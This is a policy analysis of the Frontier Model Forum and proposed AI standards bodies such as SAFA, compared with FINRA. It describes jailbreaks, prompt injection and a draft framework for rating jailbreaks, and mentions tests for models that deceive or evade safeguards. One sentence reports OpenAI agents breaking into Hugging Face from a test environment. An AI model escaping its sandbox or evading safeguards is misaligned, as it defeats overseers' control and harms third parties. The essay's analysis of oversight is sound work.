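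The founders' joint announcement of 26 July 2023, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds, a public library of technical evaluations, and secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. It also listed climate change and early cancer detection among the problems the Forum would help address. The same day, Confino (2023) suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the new body might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer, told Confino that regulators would always know less than the companies, and that preventing undue influence was the policymakers' job, not the Forum's.

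The Forum has since narrowed its work to best practices, research and information sharing, mainly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Its annual report lists an operating board but no advisory board, and its list of publications up to September 2026 contains no library of evaluations. A fully public library may have been a bad idea, because developers could train their models on the answers and some of the biology questions would be dangerous to publish.

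### Members, money and board

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. The Forum still had the same six members on 4 June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress.

The strictest language in the Forum's documents is about who may join. According to the Forum's *Membership* page as of September 2024, a member "must" publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models. It must also support outside research, help fund the Forum for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release. The page does not explain who judges the evidence or what happens to a member that stops meeting the criteria.

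A member must also be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. In 2023 the founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models, a definition that would have excluded nearly everybody if read literally. The Frontier Model Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer slightly less than a year behind the leaders could therefore qualify, so this criterion does little to keep out serious competitors. It excludes companies that only adapt other people's models, as well as universities, customers and campaigners.

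The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, published in December 2025, gives operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The money comes from members' fees, which would average $500,000 per company in fiscal 2025. The Forum spent 61 per cent of its 2025 budget on programmes and 35 per cent on administration. For comparison, Anthropic alone spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, and the nuclear operators' institute had a budget of $99 million in 2010. The Forum's budget can pay for a small staff to write reports and organise meetings, but not for inspections of six companies.

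Each member has one seat on the board:

| Company | Board member | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
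| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

At least four of the Forum's six board members work on policy or public affairs, and none represents the public. The nuclear institute's board isn't independent of its industry either, but it consists mainly of chief executives, who can order a plant manager to fix something. A head of policy can explain the Forum's recommendations to colleagues but probably can't make them postpone a release. Policy staff may also deal with governments on their companies' behalf, so the Forum's technical work is less separate from its members' lobbying at board level than its own policy against lobbying suggests.

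### What the Forum asks governments for

The Forum's tax status allows it to lobby, but it chooses not to. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a House subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might disclose information that companies gave it voluntarily.

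Meserole didn't mention a bill, and most of the testimony explained what models could do and how to defend against them. But a legislator considering a new federal reporting office would have learned that the Forum preferred to avoid one. That would be lobbying by Fagan's broad definition.

The Forum's written comments to federal agencies follow a similar pattern. In its *FMF Response* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Forum asked for investment in the science of measuring AI risks, global standards and voluntary testing by government experts. That September it offered NIST its members' consensus for a draft standard on testing (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). In March 2026 it welcomed voluntary guidelines on the security of AI agents and asked for more research on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control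 of an agent (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). These requests would give the government more work without creating new legal duties for developers.

The Forum may have avoided campaigning against regulation partly because its members disagree about the law. Anthropic's chief executive wants an agency that could block a model's release, while Meta refused to sign even the European code of practice. Disagreement between steel makers and railways probably kept the early ASTM out of politics in the same way.

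Its technical advice can still affect how strict a rule is. In a comment on NIST's draft guidance about misuse, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked the agency to clarify whether it considered its advice on assessing risks a "marginal risk" approach. Under this approach, a developer assesses how much more harm someone could do with its model than with existing tools, such as search engines. The Forum considered this appropriate for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but not always for harms like bias.

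The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a group planning an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success using a search engine, 5 per cent using the best model on the market and 6 per cent using a new model. The new model adds four percentage points over the search engine but only one over the existing model. If developers always compare a new model with the last one, ten releases that each add one point will raise the chance of success by ten points without any single release looking alarming. The Forum's comment used a search engine as its example, which would prevent some of this gradual increase. But NIST's draft also counted other AI models among the alternatives, and the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) later described the choice of baseline as an open question.

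In the same comment, the Forum warned NIST about "excessive transparency". NIST's draft advised developers to document their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and to share the methods and results. The Forum replied that this could help attackers, and that published questions might end up in training data and spoil the test. It suggested publishing some questions and keeping the rest secret. That seems a sensible compromise, provided somebody outside the company can see the secret ones.

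### Briefs and technical reports

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The briefs are short papers on subjects such as red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and biosafety thresholds. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts and those to keep private.

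The technical reports mostly explain how developers carry out their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, describes what such assessments "usually" involve and how their cost and the strength of their evidence vary. A developer could run the cheapest kind of test without contradicting this description. The June 2025 report on thresholds acknowledges questions the members had not settled, including how much risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits. The Forum rightly thought that question required public discussion, but without an answer the reports lack the number that a binding standard would need.

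A new safety team can still learn from descriptions like these what larger companies do, and an official can learn which questions to ask. But the Forum does not grade its members against the reports, and has not announced a penalty for any member that ignored one.

The Frontier Model Forum says in its annual report that it played a key role in pioneering safety frameworks. By February 2026, all six members had published one that covered advanced cyber threats, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and six of them, including Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, are not Forum members. METR had published its first comparison of these frameworks in August 2024, three months before the Forum's brief on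 what a framework should contain. The Forum probably helped to spread and refine safety frameworks, but companies were also adopting them without it.

This order of events also matters for tracing the Forum's influence on law. California made safety frameworks compulsory in SB 53 because the major developers already had them, so the state adopted the members' practice, not necessarily the Forum's text. The Forum would probably mention any law or government guideline that used its wording, but the annual report doesn't name one. NIST's website hosts a summary of the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, but that does not make it official guidance.

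The Forum's most likely route to greater influence is INCITS 594, a draft American standard on managing the risks unique to frontier AI. Meserole cited it to Congress as an effort to standardise safety frameworks and said that the Forum contributes to standards work, but didn't say how much of this draft comes from its members. INCITS is an accredited standards developer, so outsiders could comment on the draft and appeal, which they can't do with one of the Forum's own reports. Large developers in California must say how they approach national standards, and this could be one of them once it is finished.

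### Sharing warnings

The Forum took 20 months to arrange the information sharing that its founders had promised. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all six members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them; and dangerous new capabilities. A company that receives this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its tests or training a model to resist an attack.

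This limit on use is one of the few real restrictions the Forum's work places on its members. It also makes companies more willing to share, because a competitor can't legitimately use the warning to improve its products in other ways. But the agreement doesn't oblige a company to share any particular discovery, so one that found an embarrassing flaw could keep it secret.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum also used the shared information to write guidance on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It did not publish the number of warnings, how quickly companies acted on them, or which flaws they fixed. Some of these details would help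 attackers, but the yearly number of warnings and the median time to a fix probably would not. Without these figures, outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own account of the improvement.

The agreement so far covers only Forum members. If a jailbreak also works on a non-member's model, that company may not hear about it, which is bad for it and for anyone an attacker then harms. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

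Members also use the channel for commercial purposes. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more powerful one, which costs much less than training from scratch. The American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, in violation of their terms of service. According to a person familiar with US officials' estimates, the practice costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year.

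Distillation also raises a safety concern, because a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can use it if the copy's developer publishes the weights. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with distillation. The Forum's members therefore have both safety and commercial reasons to oppose it, which makes them both the Baptists and the bootleggers in Yandle's account of regulation.

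How the companies use the information matters more than why they share it. If OpenAI tells Google how to recognise an account that is copying a model, and Google decides for itself whether to close the account, the exchange resembles ordinary cooperation on cybersecurity. An agreement that none of them would serve a particular competitor would look more like the utilities' alleged refusal to supply gas for Radiant's burner. The report of the companies' cooperation describes detection, not a joint refusal to sell.

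### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders and four philanthropic donors, including the investor Jaan Tallinn, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The fund totals $12 million, several times the Forum's annual revenue. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum reports allocating over $10 million in total.

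The grants have paid for test materials that people outside the member companies can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed a test of 322 questions, many with original photographs, on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. The questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models could help someone misuse bacteria. When the annual report came out, a public version of the prompts was still awaiting a review of whether it would help attackers.

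A test created with this money is easier to verify than an improvement in a company's private safeguards, because other people can run it. But no developer has to run it, or do anything if its model gets a dangerously high score.

An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. As a result, companies whose models the grantees might criticise now control the body that distributes the remaining money. Nobody has reported interference, and most of the money had already gone out by the end of 2025. Still, if the members ever refill the fund, it would be better for a panel of outsiders to choose the recipients.

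### Rating a jailbreak

In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. It is still a draft, with comments open until 21 December. Security researchers already use a common scale, CVSS, to rate flaws in ordinary software, and the Forum wants something similar that works across different companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains its four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

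| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to keep steering the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
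| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Adding the severity and likelihood scores gives a final rating from low to critical.

Simply adding the scores could rank a jailbreak that gives an attacker little new ability above one that gives much more. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 6. Another scores 1, 1, 3 and 3, a total of 8, mostly because it is easy to find and use. The Forum therefore uses capability gain to set a minimum and maximum for the other scores, so that a widely used jailbreak with almost no effect can't get a high rating.

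Capability gain is a form of marginal risk, and its baseline changes as freely available tools improve. Suppose a jailbreak in 2026 lets a novice find a kind of software flaw that no freely available tool can find. By 2028 a model that anyone can download might do the same, and the jailbreak's gain would drop to 0. An engineer deciding what to fix first could reasonably move it down the list, because fixing it would no longer stop many attackers. But the danger to the owner of the vulnerable software would be as great as before or greater. The ratings are therefore suitable for setting a company's priorities, but a government could not use them to tell whether AI was making cyberattacks more common. The Forum warns that a jailbreak rated 0 still needs attention under a company's ordinary policies.

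Other companies' weaknesses could lower a rating in the same way, since an attacker might get equivalent help from a less protected model. This is a practical concern even within the Forum, because *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found in July that the safeguards on Forum members' leading models differed enormously.

The framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 after working on it with partners in its cybersecurity programme. Both measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do. Tom's Hardware called the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. If it did, this is the clearest case of a text passing between a member and the Forum, here from the member to the Forum. That would not be improper, since somebody has to write a first draft and the public can comment on this one,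 but reviewers from other companies should check whether the scale suits Anthropic's models better than theirs.

Business Standard describes the framework's purpose as giving developers and researchers a common way to identify the most serious problems. The framework does not oblige a developer to fix a critical jailbreak, report it or tell the person who found it what will happen next. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 for now and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

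Researchers who report jailbreaks have wanted more than this. In August 2026, Gleave complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers dispute the severity of reported flaws, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act at all. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. A shared scale could reduce the disputes about severity, but a researcher and a developer might still disagree about whether an existing tool can do the same thing, and the scale provides no one to settle that disagreement. It also doesn't address timetables or inaction.

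The framework imposes no obligations, but customers and insurers could. A large customer's contract might require a developer to fix any critical jailbreak within a week, or an insurer might charge more if the fix took longer. Such terms are hard to write without an agreed definition of "critical", so the framework could matter more than its lack of obligations suggests.

### Definitions before rules

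The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes this argument more generally. Companies share information with each other to prevent trouble, report incidents because a law or an agreement requires it, and respond to incidents to limit the damage. The Forum argues that officials who confuse these activities will write bad rules. If telling a competitor about a near miss also triggered a legal duty to report it, for example, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to tell nobody.

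The brief is also the closest the Forum comes to asking for lighter rules. The Forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, written with help from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Reporting of near misses would mostly be voluntary. It argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, and that broad ones bury officials in trivial reports.

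Suppose a broad definition produces 1,000 reports a year, of which ten are serious, and officials can investigate 100. If they can't tell which are serious, they will investigate one of the ten on average. A narrower definition that produced 100 reports, including eight of the serious ones, would let them investigate all eight, but they would never hear of the other two. Companies should be consulted about the definition because they know better than officials what can be learned from their records. However, they also know which incidents they would prefer not to report.

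A law can address the request for more time by requiring a short notice within days and a full analysis later. This would warn officials promptly without forcing a company to guess at the cause.

The argument is weakest if it means that legislators should wait until the industry has agreed on its terms. The offshore drilling regulator waited this way for 19 years, whereas Massachusetts regulated boilers without waiting for ASME's code. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, so its officials can use real reports to correct a bad definition, and the Forum's members could help interpret them.

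## Whether a standards authority founded by AI developers could bind them

The Frontier Model Forum cannot make a developer fix a jailbreak, even one it rates as critical. By the time it published its scale for rating jailbreaks, three of its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning SAFA, a body that might have more power over them. They were modeling it on FINRA, which can put an American broker out of business.

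### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, while he was running Google DeepMind. It proposed a standards body under federal oversight, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. Industry would probably provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, though Hassabis did not say how many seats they would get.

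The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counted as "frontier-class". Any developer with such a model would be covered, including foreign developers and those that publish their models' weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt, which would spare them fixed testing costs that can ruin a small firm. But Hassabis wanted the body to update the thresholds as AI improved. If they rise every year, a model released in 2028 could escape testing even though it is as capable, and as useful to an attacker, as one that needed testing in 2026. Fixed thresholds would avoid this but would gradually bring in smaller firms.

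At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It might also look for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so developers could not train their models on the answers.

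Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the night before release and still technically be taking part. Hassabis did not explain what would happen to a model that did badly at this stage. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Exclusion from the US market would be a binding penalty, but a private body cannot impose it without legal authority from the government.

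Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, but members would need legal protection to take part. A lawsuit has already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, argued in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that the plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body was run, financed and organised. She also argued that companies should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. Under Hassabis's original plan they would not have decided this alone, because the federal government would have overseen them. Her objection applies better to the version the companies took up later.

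### An agency that can block a release

A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something stricter in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to airliners, which cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. Under his proposal, outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

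The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer that trained models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. An agency could also seek to stop a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases to restrict a model already in use.

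Anthropic worried about giving an agency too much discretion, and offered several ways to limit it. Under one option, the agency could act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or an official finding by the developer or evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not block a model merely because its own experts thought it dangerous. The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic acknowledged that developers might shop around for a lenient one. It suggested that officials rate the evaluators and assign good ones at random.

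On 30 November Amodei added that developers should assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. These proposals address a gap in Hassabis's. A review in the last month before release may come too late to prevent an accident like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

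In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that AI companies already had internal safety systems and needed independent standards and audits. He preferred to keep the White House out of AI oversight. A regulator that answers to the president might hold up the models of a company he disliked. Anthropic's framework is meant to prevent this by requiring equal treatment and a fast appeal to the courts.

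The two chief executives' plans are more similar than they appear. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis would eventually keep untested models off the American market. The main difference is that Amodei wanted the power to refuse from the start.

### The stalled executive order

The White House considered creating a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's 24 September report. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, stresses instead that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true, since officials who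 already disliked the order would have found the two men's opposition useful.

Zuckerberg believed each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body in charge, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He and Huang signed the White House Accord at the end of September, but it leaves each company in charge of its own controls.

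The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. This reverses the order in the brokers' organisation model, where the government's threat comes first. It also gives opponents an easy way to delay, because a large company can keep the government waiting by not agreeing.

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for common testing and auditing on 12 September. By the end of the month, they were planning to go ahead without a federal overseer.

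### What SAFA would do

People familiar with the plans told The Information that SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before developers deploy their models
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify what developers must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors and auditing firms

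The promises could benefit most from this work. When researchers scored companies on their commitments to the White House, they found some of the commitments too vague to judge. If SAFA defined what it means to protect model weights, for example, outsiders could at least tell which companies were doing it. Certifying auditors could matter even more, because Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and nobody has written the auditing standards. But SAFA may be late, because the companies that signed the Accord promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and will probably choose them before SAFA can certify anyone.

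In September, the working group had also not decided who could join, how to define a frontier model, or whether SAFA should test models itself. Stan reported that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, with open-source developers left out of writing the rules.

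| | Hassabis, July 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | SAFA plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Qualified outsiders, perhaps later a government agency | Third parties, with in-house testing undecided |
| Who is covered | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores | Developers above thresholds for computing and money | Undecided |
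| Who supervises | The federal government | A federal agency and the courts | Nobody in government |
| Penalty for a dangerous model | None stated at first, later exclusion from the US market | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on existing models | Not set out |

People discussed for the top jobs included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser on AI to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 cautioned that some of the people on the list had not heard from the companies. Paul Christiano, a respected researcher and possible scientific adviser, was on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advised the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. His two posts illustrate how hard it is to find an expert with no ties to either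 a developer or its overseers.

None of the three companies had announced SAFA's launch by 6 December 2026, although some news aggregators have described it as already launched. In a statement reported by The Straits Times, OpenAI confirmed only that work was under way.

### How FINRA binds brokers

FINRA is a private company, but its power comes from a 1938 law that allowed brokers to form associations to police themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA took over that role in 2007.

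With narrow exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA. In return, FINRA must admit any firm that meets its criteria, and a firm it rejects can appeal to the SEC. SAFA would have no power to make developers join, so Meta could stay out. It would also have no duty to admit them, so the founders could presumably keep out a start-up that wanted to join.

**Fines.** In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, plus interest, partly for giving them misleading information. FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines, a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 in the case of John Fiero, a broker who owed it $1 million. Its fines work because a broker who doesn't pay cannot stay in the business. SAFA could write fines into a membership contract, but a developer that expected a large one could resign.

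A firm that FINRA expels must generally stop trading for the public, and a person it bars cannot work for any of its members. If SAFA expelled a developer, the developer could still sell the same model to the same customers, though it would lose the right to call itself a member and perhaps access to shared tests or warnings.

**Approval of rules.** FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which usually publishes them for comment. The law forbids rules that restrict competition more than necessary, so a small broker can object to a rule that would hurt it needlessly. But SAFA's founders could adopt a rule that no outsider had seen. They would also lack much of the protection from antitrust suits that SEC supervision of FINRA's rules gives brokers.

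**Appeals.** A broker can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. These appeals also help protect FINRA from constitutional challenges. In 2024 an appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it is probably unconstitutional for a private body to use government power in that way without supervision. Congress therefore could not give SAFA the power to shut a developer out of the market without also putting a public agency above SAFA.

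From what The Information reported, SAFA would have none of FINRA's legal powers. It could still write good standards and persuade its members to follow them, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum does now.

### FINRA's record

FINRA's defenders can point out that, by its own count, it expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people in 2018, with funding from brokers rather than taxes. A voluntary association would be unlikely to remove so many of the people who fund it.

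Critics can reply that a lot of misconduct continues. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them. But the study was possible only because FINRA requires advisers' histories to be public. No comparable record exists for AI developers, and SAFA could usefully create one.

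These figures cannot show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because there is no comparable American brokerage industry that operates without it. But there was an earlier scandal when dealers had too much influence over their own regulator.

In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of them. If dealers use only even eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices must be at least 25 cents, instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them would pay the dealers at least $250 instead of $125.

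The dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police them, and the association agreed to spend $100 million over five years to improve its enforcement. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. SEC oversight had not prevented the association from neglecting its job, but the SEC could at least force it to change once outsiders had found the problem.

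### Who could stand above SAFA

The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026. It already evaluates frontier models for the government, and its officials would understand a technical argument with a developer. But the Associated Press reported in 2026 that it had a budget of about $10 million and that its top post was vacant. The SEC has about $2 billion a year, and FINRA itself spends more than $1 billion. According to 李, some members of SAFA's working group doubted that CAISSI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add their own.

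That might be a sensible division of labour, since developers can afford computing power that CAISSI can't. But if SAFA does most of the testing, CAISSI will find it harder to tell when SAFA's tests are too easy. More money would make CAISSI a better-informed adviser, but it would still have no power to approve a private body's rules, hear appeals or fine anybody until Congress changed the law.

The government does have one severe penalty available. HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) describes the "voluntary" review of new models under Trump's June 2026 order as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer that refuses the review could therefore lose its foreign customers.

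Export controls are a real threat but a poor substitute for the SEC. They are meant for national security, and a government can use them on a model without judging whether its developer followed a safety standard. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed in June that Washington had shown it was willing to stop a frontier model from spreading, but had not settled who should decide or what evidence they should need. A developer that doesn't know what would trigger a penalty cannot easily avoid it by behaving well. SAFA's standards could help if officials agreed to rely on them, though the companies would then be helping to decide what they could be penalized for.

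*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive claims covers broken promises under the Accord. The same power might cover a developer that advertised its membership of SAFA while ignoring the rules. But the commission would be enforcing honesty rather than safety, and a developer that openly announced it was leaving SAFA would not have deceived anyone.

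New York's new AI office may come closest to a supervisor with powers of its own, because it can write rules from January 2027. But it has no authority over SAFA, and one state would have trouble supervising a national body whose largest members opposed it.

### What could make leaving expensive

A private body can't enforce a penalty that costs a member more than resigning would. Suppose a SAFA rule would make a developer delay a model for a month and lose $300 million in profit, and that SAFA membership is worth $100 million to the developer in reputation and shared information. If SAFA threatened a $500 million fine, the developer would resign, lose the $100 million and release the model on time. To make the developer wait, somebody outside SAFA would have to add at least $200 million to the cost of leaving.

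Customers could bind developers by buying only from members. If banks, hospitals and government departments did this, and their business was worth $250 million in profit, resigning would cost a developer $350 million, so it would wait. Buyers could impose this requirement through their contracts, without a new law. But they will mostly insist on standards that protect themselves. A bank cares much more about whether an AI agent might leak its accounts than about whether the same model would help a stranger make a virus. Government departments have broader interests, but SAFA would have to let outsiders in to qualify for the federal preference for private standards.

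An insurer might charge a developer more for leaving SAFA, or refuse to cover it, as the nuclear operators' insurer would if an operator left INPO. In the example, a higher premium of $50 million would not be enough to keep the developer in SAFA, though it would help if leaving also lost the developer some customers. Large developers can also bear many losses themselves and do without insurance. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer much more influence, provided the insurer had enough experience of AI accidents to know which precautions reduced them.

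Companies that rent out computing power could impose a far larger penalty. A developer that lost its data centres might be unable to serve any customers, so the threat would exceed $300 million. It would not work against every developer. Google has its own data centres, whereas Anthropic rents computing power from Google, its competitor and fellow founder of SAFA. If Google and the other providers agreed to refuse service to expelled developers, they would also risk a lawsuit like Radiant's. A provider that wrote a safety condition into its own contracts without consulting its rivals would face less legal risk, but it might hesitate to enforce the condition against one of its biggest customers.

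A statute could apply to all the developers at once. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would barely change the calculation in the example, even for a developer that had promised in its safety framework to follow SAFA's standards. The maximum European fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $600 million, would be twice the cost of the delay. Exclusion from the market, which Hassabis proposed for a later stage of his standards body, would cost even more.

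But a law that forced every developer to follow SAFA's standards would also make it easier for the founders to harm their rivals. When Congress made brokers join a private association, it gave them a right to be admitted and a way to appeal, and had the SEC review the association's rules. Developers outside SAFA would need the same protections.

Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate's commerce committee from January, published a different plan on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write the standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. SAFA could still draft tests and send them to NIST, but NIST could reject any it thought too easy.
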